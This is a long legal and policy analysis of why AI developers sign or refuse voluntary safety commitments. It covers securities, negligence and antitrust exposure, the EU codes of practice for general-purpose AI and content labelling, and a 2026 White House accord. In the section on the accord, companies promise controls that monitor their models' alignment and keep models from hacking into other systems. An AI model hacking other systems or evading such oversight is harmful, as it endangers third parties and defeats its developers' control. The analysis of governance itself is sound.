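A company's legal exposure increases when it first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who can trace their shares to the offering must prove that a statement in the registration documents was material and either false or misleading, but not that the company knew it was false. The statutory protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, which gives some idea of how large such a claim could be.

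The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". That phrase would be very hard to sue over, for the same reasons as Cigna's. The filing also identifies Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Shareholders with a large enough stake can ask a court to enforce that duty, which makes it more binding than most pledges.

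Companies also protect themselves by disclosing what could go wrong. Anthropic spends about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). After that disclosure, investors would find it hard to argue that the company had hidden the danger. The protection is incomplete, because courts have let suits proceed against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened.

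Fear of liability to investors seems unlikely to have caused many refusals. Anthropic was listed as a full signer of the EU code in September 2026, weeks before it filed its prospectus. Its lawyers had strong reason at that time to look for promises the company might not keep.

### Negligence: undertakings and industry codes

In a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the plaintiff harm. A voluntary commitment might help the plaintiff prove that the duty existed or show what reasonable care required.

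People generally have no duty to protect strangers, but they may acquire one by starting to protect them. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but once it ran one and ships relied on the light, the government was liable for letting it go out. The usual test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many courts follow. The defendant must have undertaken a service that it should have recognised as necessary to protect others, and then performed it carelessly. The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness increased the risk of physical harm, that the defendant had taken over somebody else's duty, or that someone relied on the undertaking.

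A pledge fits this test badly. The *Restatement* leaves open whether a promise is enough if the company never begins to carry it out, and most injured users will not have read the pledge, so they will not have relied on it. Courts also read undertakings narrowly. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical owed no duty to women with silicone breast implants, although it had researched the toxicity of silicone for the company that made the implants.

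A signature could matter more if a particular organisation relied on it. Suppose a developer promises to warn a government agency before releasing any model that could help someone make a pathogen, and the agency stops running its own tests as a result. If the developer then fails to warn it and people are hurt, lawyers for the injured could credibly argue that the promise left their clients less protected than if it had never been made. But a private letter to the agency would have the same effect as a public signature.

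Drafting a standard may occasionally create more legal risk than signing it. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington appeals court upheld a verdict against a trade association for swimming pool companies after a diver was paralysed. The association had published a standard for diving boards and pools and had not changed it after learning that it was unsafe for some divers. The defendant was the association, not the companies that sat on its committees, and few courts have imposed this kind of liability. But declining to sign would not clearly protect a developer that wrote a safety threshold and knew it was too lax.

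Industry codes instead serve as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a student lost his leg after staff mishandled his plaster cast. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider hospital accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws, though neither settled whether the hospital was negligent. Judges have long held that an entire industry can be careless. In the most famous such case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats sailed into a storm because they lacked working radios, which few tug owners supplied at the time.

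Refusing to sign offers little protection against this use of a code. A plaintiff can tell the jury that other developers test for a certain danger and that the defendant did not, whether or not the defendant signed. Signing makes that argument somewhat easier, since a company that promised to run a test cannot say it had never heard of the test or thought it impossible. But a signer that followed the code can use its compliance as evidence that it took reasonable care. Each company that signs and complies also slightly strengthens the evidence against those that don't.

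Courts are often reluctant to hold a company to a higher standard just because it set one for itself. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a case about a customer who slipped on a puddle, the Indiana Supreme Court held that the store's manual did not define ordinary care, since a company may ask its staff to be more careful than the law requires. The manual could still be evidence. A developer could make the same argument about a demanding pledge, although the argument would probably be less convincing if a dozen competitors had also signed the pledge.

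Developers that don't sign commitments still get sued. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, was not among the companies that made the 2023 White House commitments. In 2024 a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging among other things that its product was defective and that it had been negligent. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Those claims depended on what the chatbot did and how the company had designed it.

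### Antitrust

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies agreed on something and that the agreement harmed competition. Private plaintiffs must also show that the loss of competition injured them, and those who win get three times their damages. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they were reasonable.

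A joint promise to slow down development or withhold a product can look like an agreement to limit output, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, a question for Congress to decide. In 1969 the Justice Department had also accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control technology, and they settled by accepting a ban on such agreements.

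On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this gives customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The case centres on the phrase quoted in the title of Law360's report, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

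The alleged agreement took place almost entirely in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement signed by senior employees of several labs, who acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

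On these allegations, no company had signed a joint text, which may be the weakest part of the case. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to plead facts that make an agreement plausible, not just parallel behaviour. Four executives can share an opinion about what the industry should do without committing their companies to do it. If they had all signed a promise to delay their next models, the plaintiffs would have had direct evidence of an agreement. A signature therefore adds more exposure under antitrust law than under any of the other doctrines.

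Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not pace development on its own and that most of the effort has to be industry-wide. That could help the defense, because it suggests that Anthropic had not yet bound itself to anything. It could also help plaintiffs if the companies all slowed down later, since they would argue that none of them would have done so without an understanding. Proving a loss would still be hard, because a court would need to estimate how good the chatbots would have become without the slowdown.

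The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A challenge to joint lobbying would probably fail, because courts generally protect it from antitrust claims. So rivals can ask together for a law that slows all of them, but they risk triple damages if they promise each other to slow down.

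By early December 2026 there had been no reported ruling on whether the suit could proceed, and no reported dismissal or settlement.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei anticipated this problem in the essay, where he wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs "or at least enable[d]" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Huamani reports that Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both could be right, since they may have had different activities in mind. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of joint testing or shared information about threats, and they would probably allow most such work, but an agreement about when to release a model is much riskier.

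Several writers think that uncertainty deters useful cooperation anyway. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes this case for joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that even the perception that regulators might act can deter a cautious company. Companies also have less official guidance than before. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. The institute was responding to the agencies' inquiry into possible new guidelines.

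The evidence for this deterrent effect is thin. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on the market. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cites this exercise and repeats Lawfare's suggestion that antitrust worries may limit work on unreleased models. They may, but companies also have an obvious commercial reason not to show a rival their unreleased products. A better example comes from outside AI. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into four carmakers that had voluntarily agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government required. It closed the case a few months later without taking action, but other carmakers could see that signing a voluntary commitment had led to an investigation.

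New guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department would make an investigation less likely, and judges might find them persuasive. They would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing, because generally only Congress can grant immunity from the Sherman Act. Encouragement from the White House is not a defence either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known of it and approved.

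### Which wording creates exposure

These doctrines turn on what a text commits the company to. The clauses in the table below are invented.

| Clause | Most likely claim | What a signature adds |
|---|---|---|
| "We are committed to developing AI responsibly." | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| "We aim to publish a safety report for each major model." | Deception, if the company had no such plan | Little |
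| "Outside experts test every model before we release it." | Deception or securities fraud, if it is untrue | Much, unless the company already says so elsewhere |
| "We will warn hospitals within 24 hours of a dangerous fault." | Negligence, if hospitals rely on it | Some |
| "We will delay our next model if the other signers do." | Antitrust | A great deal |

A statement about present conduct carries more legal risk than a promise about the future. Anyone who finds one untested model can show that the third clause is false, but a company that misses the aim in the second clause can say that it tried. Fixed deadlines, words such as "every", and promises about what users will see also make a breach easy to prove. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), an anonymous messaging app had told users that it would unmask and ban people who bullied others, and allegedly never did. The federal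 appeals court in San Francisco let the misrepresentation claims proceed but rejected the claims that the app was defectively designed.

The last clause creates a different danger because it makes each company's restraint depend on its rivals', which is close to what a plaintiff has to prove. Activation thresholds, which make a commitment binding only once enough other companies have signed, are meant to solve the free-rider problem but carry the same legal risk. That risk should be fairly low if the commitment is to run tests or publish reports, but much higher if it is to slow down.

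If fear of lawsuits explains refusals, we would expect companies to argue over individual words during drafting. They would ask to replace "will" with "aim to", try to remove deadlines, object to anything about the pace of development, and then sign if they got these changes. This fear is a more plausible reason for refusing a long, precise text, especially one that requires something the company has never promised elsewhere. It is hard to explain a refusal to sign a page of general aspirations this way.

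## Case evidence: the European codes of practice for AI

Most of the largest developers signed the EU code for general-purpose AI, even though it is long and precise and supports a law with heavy fines. A company afraid of making enforceable promises should have been very reluctant to sign it. Google signed but published objections, xAI accepted only one chapter, and Meta refused altogether. A year later the EU released a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, and Meta signed it.

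### How experts wrote the code for general-purpose AI

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright, and the other three handled risk assessment, technical risk reduction and company governance for the most advanced models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, chaired the group on technical measures. The experts published drafts in November, December and March and took comments on each. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process.

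The final version of the code was due on 2 May 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* reports that the Commission postponed it to the summer amid criticism from several sides and "an intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants". The US mission to the EU had also written to the Commission, calling the code "excessively burdensome" and asking for its withdrawal, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

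In May an AI Office official told Kroet (2025) that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the code since the new US administration took office. The official had some interest in playing down the pressure, but if the remark is accurate, the companies' objections did not depend much on Washington's support.

### What the companies asked for and what changed

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, quotes a confidential Meta lobbying paper from early 2025. In it Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and warned that it would seriously endanger European innovation in AI. In February Kaplan said publicly that Meta would not sign the draft as it stood. The same month Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, criticized the draft's measures on copyright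 and outside testing, which he thought went beyond the AI Act. xAI left much less of a public record, and its objections became widely known only when it announced which chapter it would sign.

Several later changes favored the companies. The second draft would have required every developer of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft made this optional. The third draft still expected signers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether datasets they got from others had been compiled in line with copyright holders' wishes, a measure the final code dropped. The drafters kept independent outside testing, which Google had opposed, but allowed exceptions.

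The number of commitments also fell. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had two for all providers and sixteen more for providers of the most advanced models, while the final code has two and ten. The drafters merged several commitments and kept most of their content, so the change was smaller than the drop from sixteen to ten makes it look.

Meta had an open invitation to sign, it had objected to a draft in writing, and the next drafts changed in the direction it wanted. This does not prove that Meta caused any particular change, because many participants wanted a lighter text and the experts may have made some of these decisions on their own. Meta's refusal nearly meets the test set out at the start, lacking only a specific request from Meta that matches a specific edit. xAI's refusal is a weaker case because there is less evidence of what it asked for.

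Meta kept objecting after the negotiations ended, which suggests that its disagreement was real. A company that is still negotiating has a reason to exaggerate its complaints, so the paper from early 2025 is not very strong evidence by itself. But on 18 July Kaplan made much the same complaint about the final text, which had become somewhat less demanding.

### The complaint about privileged access

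Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, argued in April 2025 that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules. They cited interviews and lobbying papers, according to Euronews (2025). Providers had workshops with the chairs, while other participants were often limited to upvoting questions on Slido, an audience Q&A app. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

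Some participants in the drafting shared these concerns. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) calls the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. In June, Euronews (2025) reported that the two campaign groups had since complained to the EU Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, about possible conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired.

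The AI Office had announced the provider workshops in advance, explaining that providers were the main companies the code was meant for. Article 56 of the AI Act also supports this approach. It allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code, and gives civil society, academics and other companies the lesser role of supporting the process. It is also sensible to ask the people who train these models whether a proposed measure is workable.

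This reply addresses the workshops well but is much weaker on the claim about exclusive access to the text. If only a few companies saw a late draft, nobody else could object to late changes, however many people had commented on earlier drafts.

The complaint that providers had more influence than anyone else is only limited help in explaining why developers decline to sign. If they did, it is harder to explain Meta's refusal as the result of losing the argument. The companies that signed had the same privileges, so access to the drafters probably doesn't explain why Google signed and Meta refused.

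### What signing the code does

The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model for the AI Office and for companies that build products on the model. The copyright chapter covers how a developer collects training data from the web and responds to complaints. The safety and security chapter is by far the longest. It applies only to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signers write a framework for managing severe risks, test their models against it, report the results to the AI Office, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

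Signing makes it easier for a company to show compliance with the Act but doesn't give it immunity. Under Article 53, a company is legally presumed to comply if it follows an official European technical standard, but not if it follows a code. According to the code's introduction, adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code alone. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine, which is probably why signers expect smaller fines. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum would have been nearly $5 billion, so even a modest reduction could be worth a great deal to a company that thought a fine was likely.

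Two features of the code should reduce the fear of precedent. Signing doesn't commit a company to later versions, since the European Commission will invite signers to sign any updated text. Signers also sit on a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which works on how to apply the code consistently. A company worried about where the code might lead would have more say as a member of the taskforce.

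In July 2025, however, signing brought few immediate legal benefits. The Commission had no power to fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. Models on the market by 2 August 2025, including Meta's Llama models of the time, did not have to comply until August 2027. The AI Office promised to treat signers as acting in good faith if they needed more time to carry out their commitments, but the Commission could not fine non-signers before August 2026 either.

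The code has no deadline for signing, so a company with doubts could have said nothing, waited a year to see how the AI Office behaved, and signed just before enforcement began. Meta's public refusal went further than caution required, even if the company mainly wanted to pre-empt journalists' questions.

### How the developers responded

OpenAI said soon after the code was published that it would sign. Google and Anthropic had not yet announced their positions when Meta refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Meta therefore could not have known how isolated it would be. Anthropic said it would sign three days after Meta's refusal. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signers on 1 August, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

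The list of full signers has since shrunk to 21, but only small organisations dropped off, some of which may never have built a general-purpose model. The big companies stayed, and a few others joined, such as the image-model developer Black Forest Labs.

Google published its reservations when it announced that it would sign. In a blog post quoted in *EU's AI Act enters new enforcement phase* (2025), it warned that the code could hold back AI in Europe if it departed from the EU's copyright rules, delayed approvals or made companies reveal trade secrets. Each complaint concerns a specific part of the code: the copyright chapter, the safety assessments before release, and the documentation. Google also acknowledged that the final text improved on the early drafts. The reservations have no legal effect, but they put Google's reading of the code on record in case of a later dispute with the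 AI Office.

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation. This choice is difficult to explain by the amount of work involved. The chapter xAI accepted contains ten of the twelve commitments, and the two chapters it refused contain one each.

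Litigation exposure explains xAI's refusal to sign the copyright chapter much better than its refusal to sign the transparency chapter. The copyright chapter covers the subject on which a developer has the most potential plaintiffs. Authors, publishers and record companies were already suing AI developers over training data, and a developer's written promise about how it collects data could help them. The transparency chapter requires documentation that developers send to regulators and business customers but don't have to publish. Reluctance to reveal training data would account for both refusals. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which suggests that this reluctance is real and isn't confined to Europe.

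The French developer Mistral signed the code after joining other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act for two years. Kaplan cited those companies' concerns in explaining Meta's decision not to sign. A company can think a law is premature, fail to stop it, and still conclude that the code is the easiest way to comply.

Google, xAI and Meta had overlapping complaints but made three different decisions, so the complaints alone cannot explain the decisions. Something else must have affected the benefits of signing, most plausibly the companies' customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral all sell models or cloud services to European businesses. Those businesses may have their own duties under the AI Act, and they want suppliers whose paperwork is in order. In 2025 Meta gave its main models away and earned almost all its revenue from advertising,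 so signing would have reassured few of its paying customers.

This is an inference from the list of signers, and no company has confirmed it, but it fits competitive signalling aimed at business customers.

### Meta's two reasons

Kaplan's first reason, that the code created legal uncertainties for developers, had some basis. The Commission published its guidelines on who counts as a provider only on 18 July, the day Meta refused to sign, and did not confirm the code as an adequate way to comply until 1 August. Parts of the safety chapter also depend on judgement. For example, a developer sets its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and can't be sure that the AI Office will agree with them.

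But legal uncertainty is mostly a reason to sign where the Commission is concerned, because a company that refuses the code faces the same law with less guidance. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", a requirement that is easier to misread than the code's detailed measures. Meta still has to satisfy the AI Office, and it has to work out for itself what would be enough.

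The argument is stronger for claims brought by other people. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a company as misleading consumers if it tells them it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. Consumer groups can sue under that rule in many EU countries. A court might not regard the AI code as a code of conduct in this sense, and a signer could avoid most of the risk by keeping the code out of its marketing. Still, such a claim would exist only because the company had signed. If Meta's lawyers had something like this in mind, "legal uncertainties" would be a fair description.

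Kaplan's second reason was that the code contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission rejects this in a published answer, saying that the code creates no new obligations and does not extend existing ones. Comparing the code with the Act gives each side some support.

| Subject | What the AI Act requires | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Technical documentation, with contents listed in an annex | A standard form covering mostly the same items |
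| Copyright | A policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs | Keeping web crawlers off known piracy sites, reducing the risk of infringing outputs, and a contact for complaints |
| Testing | Evaluation of the most advanced models, including adversarial testing | Independent outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Reports "without undue delay" | First reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

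The deadlines for reporting incidents make a vague duty precise, which is what a code of practice is for. The provision on outside evaluators is a better example of overreach, because the Act's preamble mentions outside testing as an alternative to internal testing. So is the provision on infringing outputs, since the Act requires only a copyright policy and singles out opt-outs from training. Lawyers could argue that a serious copyright policy must also cover outputs, and organisations of European authors and publishers complained that the final version of the copyright chapter protected them too little.

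"Far beyond" is therefore an exaggeration, but the code goes further than the Act in a few places. The Commission's answer is formally correct, since no company has to follow the code, but it is less convincing in practice. If the AI Office asks non-signers to compare their measures with the code's, a developer that uses no outside evaluators will have to explain why its own testing is as good. The additions would then affect every developer to some degree. Overreach is therefore a good argument for changing the code during drafting but a weaker one for refusing to sign it, because refusing avoids only part of the burden.

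*AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that, the day before Meta's announcement, the Commission had confirmed that companies could adopt some chapters and leave out others. Meta could have signed the transparency chapter, where the code adds little to the Act, and refused the rest as overreach. It would have gained easier supervision on transparency and kept its objection intact. Its refusal of every chapter suggests that its reasons were not all about particular measures. It may have disliked the whole arrangement, thought that one chapter wasn't worth the trouble, or wanted a refusal that nobody could mistake for partial approval.

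Compliance costs also don't fully explain why xAI signed the safety chapter and Meta didn't. By July 2025 both companies had published at least draft frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, so both had begun the work that the chapter requires. The chapter might have been more burdensome for Meta because it released its models' weights. Anyone can run and modify a model once its weights are released, which makes the model hard to monitor or withdraw. But Mistral also released weights for many of its models, and it signed all three chapters.

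### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical discussions with developers as the Commission's preferred first step, with formal powers in reserve. It also reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the code.

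The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral did not immediately say whether they had heard from the Commission.

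Virkkunen said that the Commission had not sent safety requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. On this account, the Commission chose recipients based more on past cooperation than on whether they had signed, although signers had probably cooperated more.

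Signing has not exempted companies from the Commission's questions. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signers, for more information on how many recent safety incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. A signer that has a serious incident should evidently expect questions, and might hear more from the AI Office than a non-signer that has had none. The promised difference in treatment may well be real, but there is little public evidence of it so far.

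The AI Office also has limited capacity to pursue anyone. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more. The Commission also faced political pressure. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. An American developer deciding whether to sign the code could reasonably give less weight to the risk of a large fine.

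Neither Meta nor xAI had changed its position on the code by September 2026. Meta was still absent from the European Commission's list, and xAI, by then part of Musk's company SpaceX, was still listed for the safety chapter only. If Meta had been waiting to see how the rules worked, the weeks before 2 August 2026 were the obvious time to sign, but it did not. There is no sign that Meta has lost access to the European market by refusing. At the end of November the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming release of its Muse agent in the EU, according to Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*.

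The code seems to be becoming the standard for all providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the EU authorities, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act itself requires non-signers only to comply with the law. If Mätzler has described the AI Office's expectations accurately, a company that feared the code would become a de facto requirement was right, but refusing to sign did not prevent it. If Meta had signed, it would at least have had a seat on the taskforce that discusses how to apply the text.

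### The code on labelling AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Companies that use such systems professionally must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. To help companies comply, the Commission had independent experts draft a second code. The experts began in November 2025, with contributions from AI developers, makers of detection tools, publishers, academics and civil society groups. The Commission published the final text in June 2026.

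Section 1 of the code covers marking and detection by providers, and Section 2 covers visible labelling by professional users. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that a company may sign either section or both but can't pick individual commitments within a section. The drafters accommodated some existing practices. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes, for instance, that media companies can rely on their usual editorial procedures to qualify for an exception to the labelling rule.

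The legal effect is much like that of the first code, but a signer can now rely on the code whichever authority is responsible. This is useful because national authorities enforce much of Article 50, and a company might otherwise have to defend its watermarks in several countries.

Signatures were also conditional on the Commission finding the code adequate. It asked for them by 27 July, before it had finished that assessment. Companies therefore did not have to worry, as they might have with the first code in July 2025, about committing themselves to a text that turned out to have no legal value.

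About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small or recently founded. By September the European Commission listed 95 signers for Section 1 and 192 for Section 2, with some organisations on both lists. The table shows how the largest developers had responded to the two codes by then.

| Developer | General-purpose AI code | Labelling code, Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
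| Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | All three chapters | Signed |
| Google | All three chapters, with reservations | Signed |
| Amazon | All three chapters | Not listed |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Not listed |
| Meta | None | Signed |

None of these companies appears under Section 2. They may have decided it doesn't apply to them, since the duty to disclose a deepfake usually falls on whoever publishes it. But the Commission invites companies that act in both roles to sign both sections, so a developer that uses AI in its own advertising or public communications could have signed Section 2.

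In summer 2026 Meta signed the European code on content transparency but stayed outside another European code, though the duties behind both became enforceable, at least in part, on the same day. General hostility to Brussels, a change in the political climate and the approach of enforcement can't explain the difference, since all of these applied to both codes. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026), an Italian commentator's blog post, takes the signature as a sign that Meta had opposed European rules on ideological grounds and eventually came to see their merits. That seems too generous to the EU, because Meta still hadn't signed the other code.

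The difference must lie mainly in the codes themselves, or in what Meta had already said about them. Meta had been labelling AI-generated images on Facebook and Instagram since 2024, and it sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that writes technical standards for recording where an image or video came from. The labelling code does not cover training data or dangerous capabilities, and it does not require outside evaluators. Meta signed the code that was close to its existing practice and refused the one that would have required more of it. Compliance cost predicts this pattern, but a sincere objection to the measures in the first code would also explain it.

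Pride may also have played a part. Had Meta signed the general-purpose code in 2026, it would have been reversing a public refusal, and journalists would have reported it as a retreat. Meta had not previously refused the labelling code. Pride would help explain why Meta stayed out of the general-purpose code in 2026, but it can't explain why Meta refused to sign in 2025.

Meta's second decision also weakens the case for competitive signalling, at least in its simplest form. If Meta had wanted to be known in Washington as the company that refuses European codes, it probably would not have joined about 190 others on a Commission list. Its 2025 announcement could still have been a signal about that particular code.

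Amazon's choices were the reverse of Meta's. It had accepted the much more demanding code in full, so fear of lawsuits or precedent probably doesn't explain its absence from the labelling list. It may have been slow with the form, or satisfied with its own watermarking. xAI's absence fits its earlier reluctance to accept transparency commitments, but xAI may equally not have got round to signing.

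## Case evidence: the White House accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Comparing the drafts of the EU code for general-purpose AI shows how it changed. Three shorter texts from autumn 2026 were published only in final form, so it is much harder to tell which companies shaped them or even had the chance to sign. Several large developers did not endorse at least one of these texts, but none of these cases fully meets the test set out at the start, which requires that a developer had a documented influence on the text, had an open invitation to sign and did not endorse it.

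### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies agreed on a page of promises about how the companies would supervise their own models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signers as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and calls the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models do what their developers intend. It also promises to give its oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. The other two layers of control are outside evaluators and an independent board committee that reviews internal reports on the controls.

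A recent intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, prompted the promise about hacking. The intrusion had also set off the latest wave of concern about safety, and OpenAI was facing a class action over it. The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

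Trump's phrase does not protect the signers from legal claims. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that could treat a broken promise as deception.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before the signing. The dinner was for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, according to Stan. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang encouraged other guests to back it. All of this took at most nine days, whereas the experts who wrote the EU code needed more than nine months.

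Zuckerberg and Huang had good reason to write a text that their own companies could accept, and both companies signed it. Zuckerberg may also have been thinking about legislation. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of a federal law. Trump opposes such a law, and Duball reports that Johnson dismissed an earlier House report's legislative proposals as "rendered obsolete". This fits the theory that companies restrain themselves to prevent legislation. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Meta would do fairly well in either case, because a law based on the accord would start from wording Zuckerberg had chosen.

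Nadella and Bezos came to the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Both men may well have seen the draft in advance, since Zuckerberg had circulated it and Huang had been canvassing the guests. But no report names them among the recipients or mentions a change either of them requested.

Bezos's presence is also weak evidence about Amazon. He chairs its board, but he stepped down as chief executive in 2021, and since 2025 he has helped run his own AI company, Project Prometheus. He may not have been representing Amazon, and its chief executive would normally decide whether to sign.

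It is also unclear whether anyone asked Microsoft and Amazon to sign. Zuckerberg told reporters outside the White House that this was an accord "that the whole industry could come to", which suggests that other companies were welcome. But his remark doesn't show that anyone invited them, and the coverage of the accord includes no explanation from either company.

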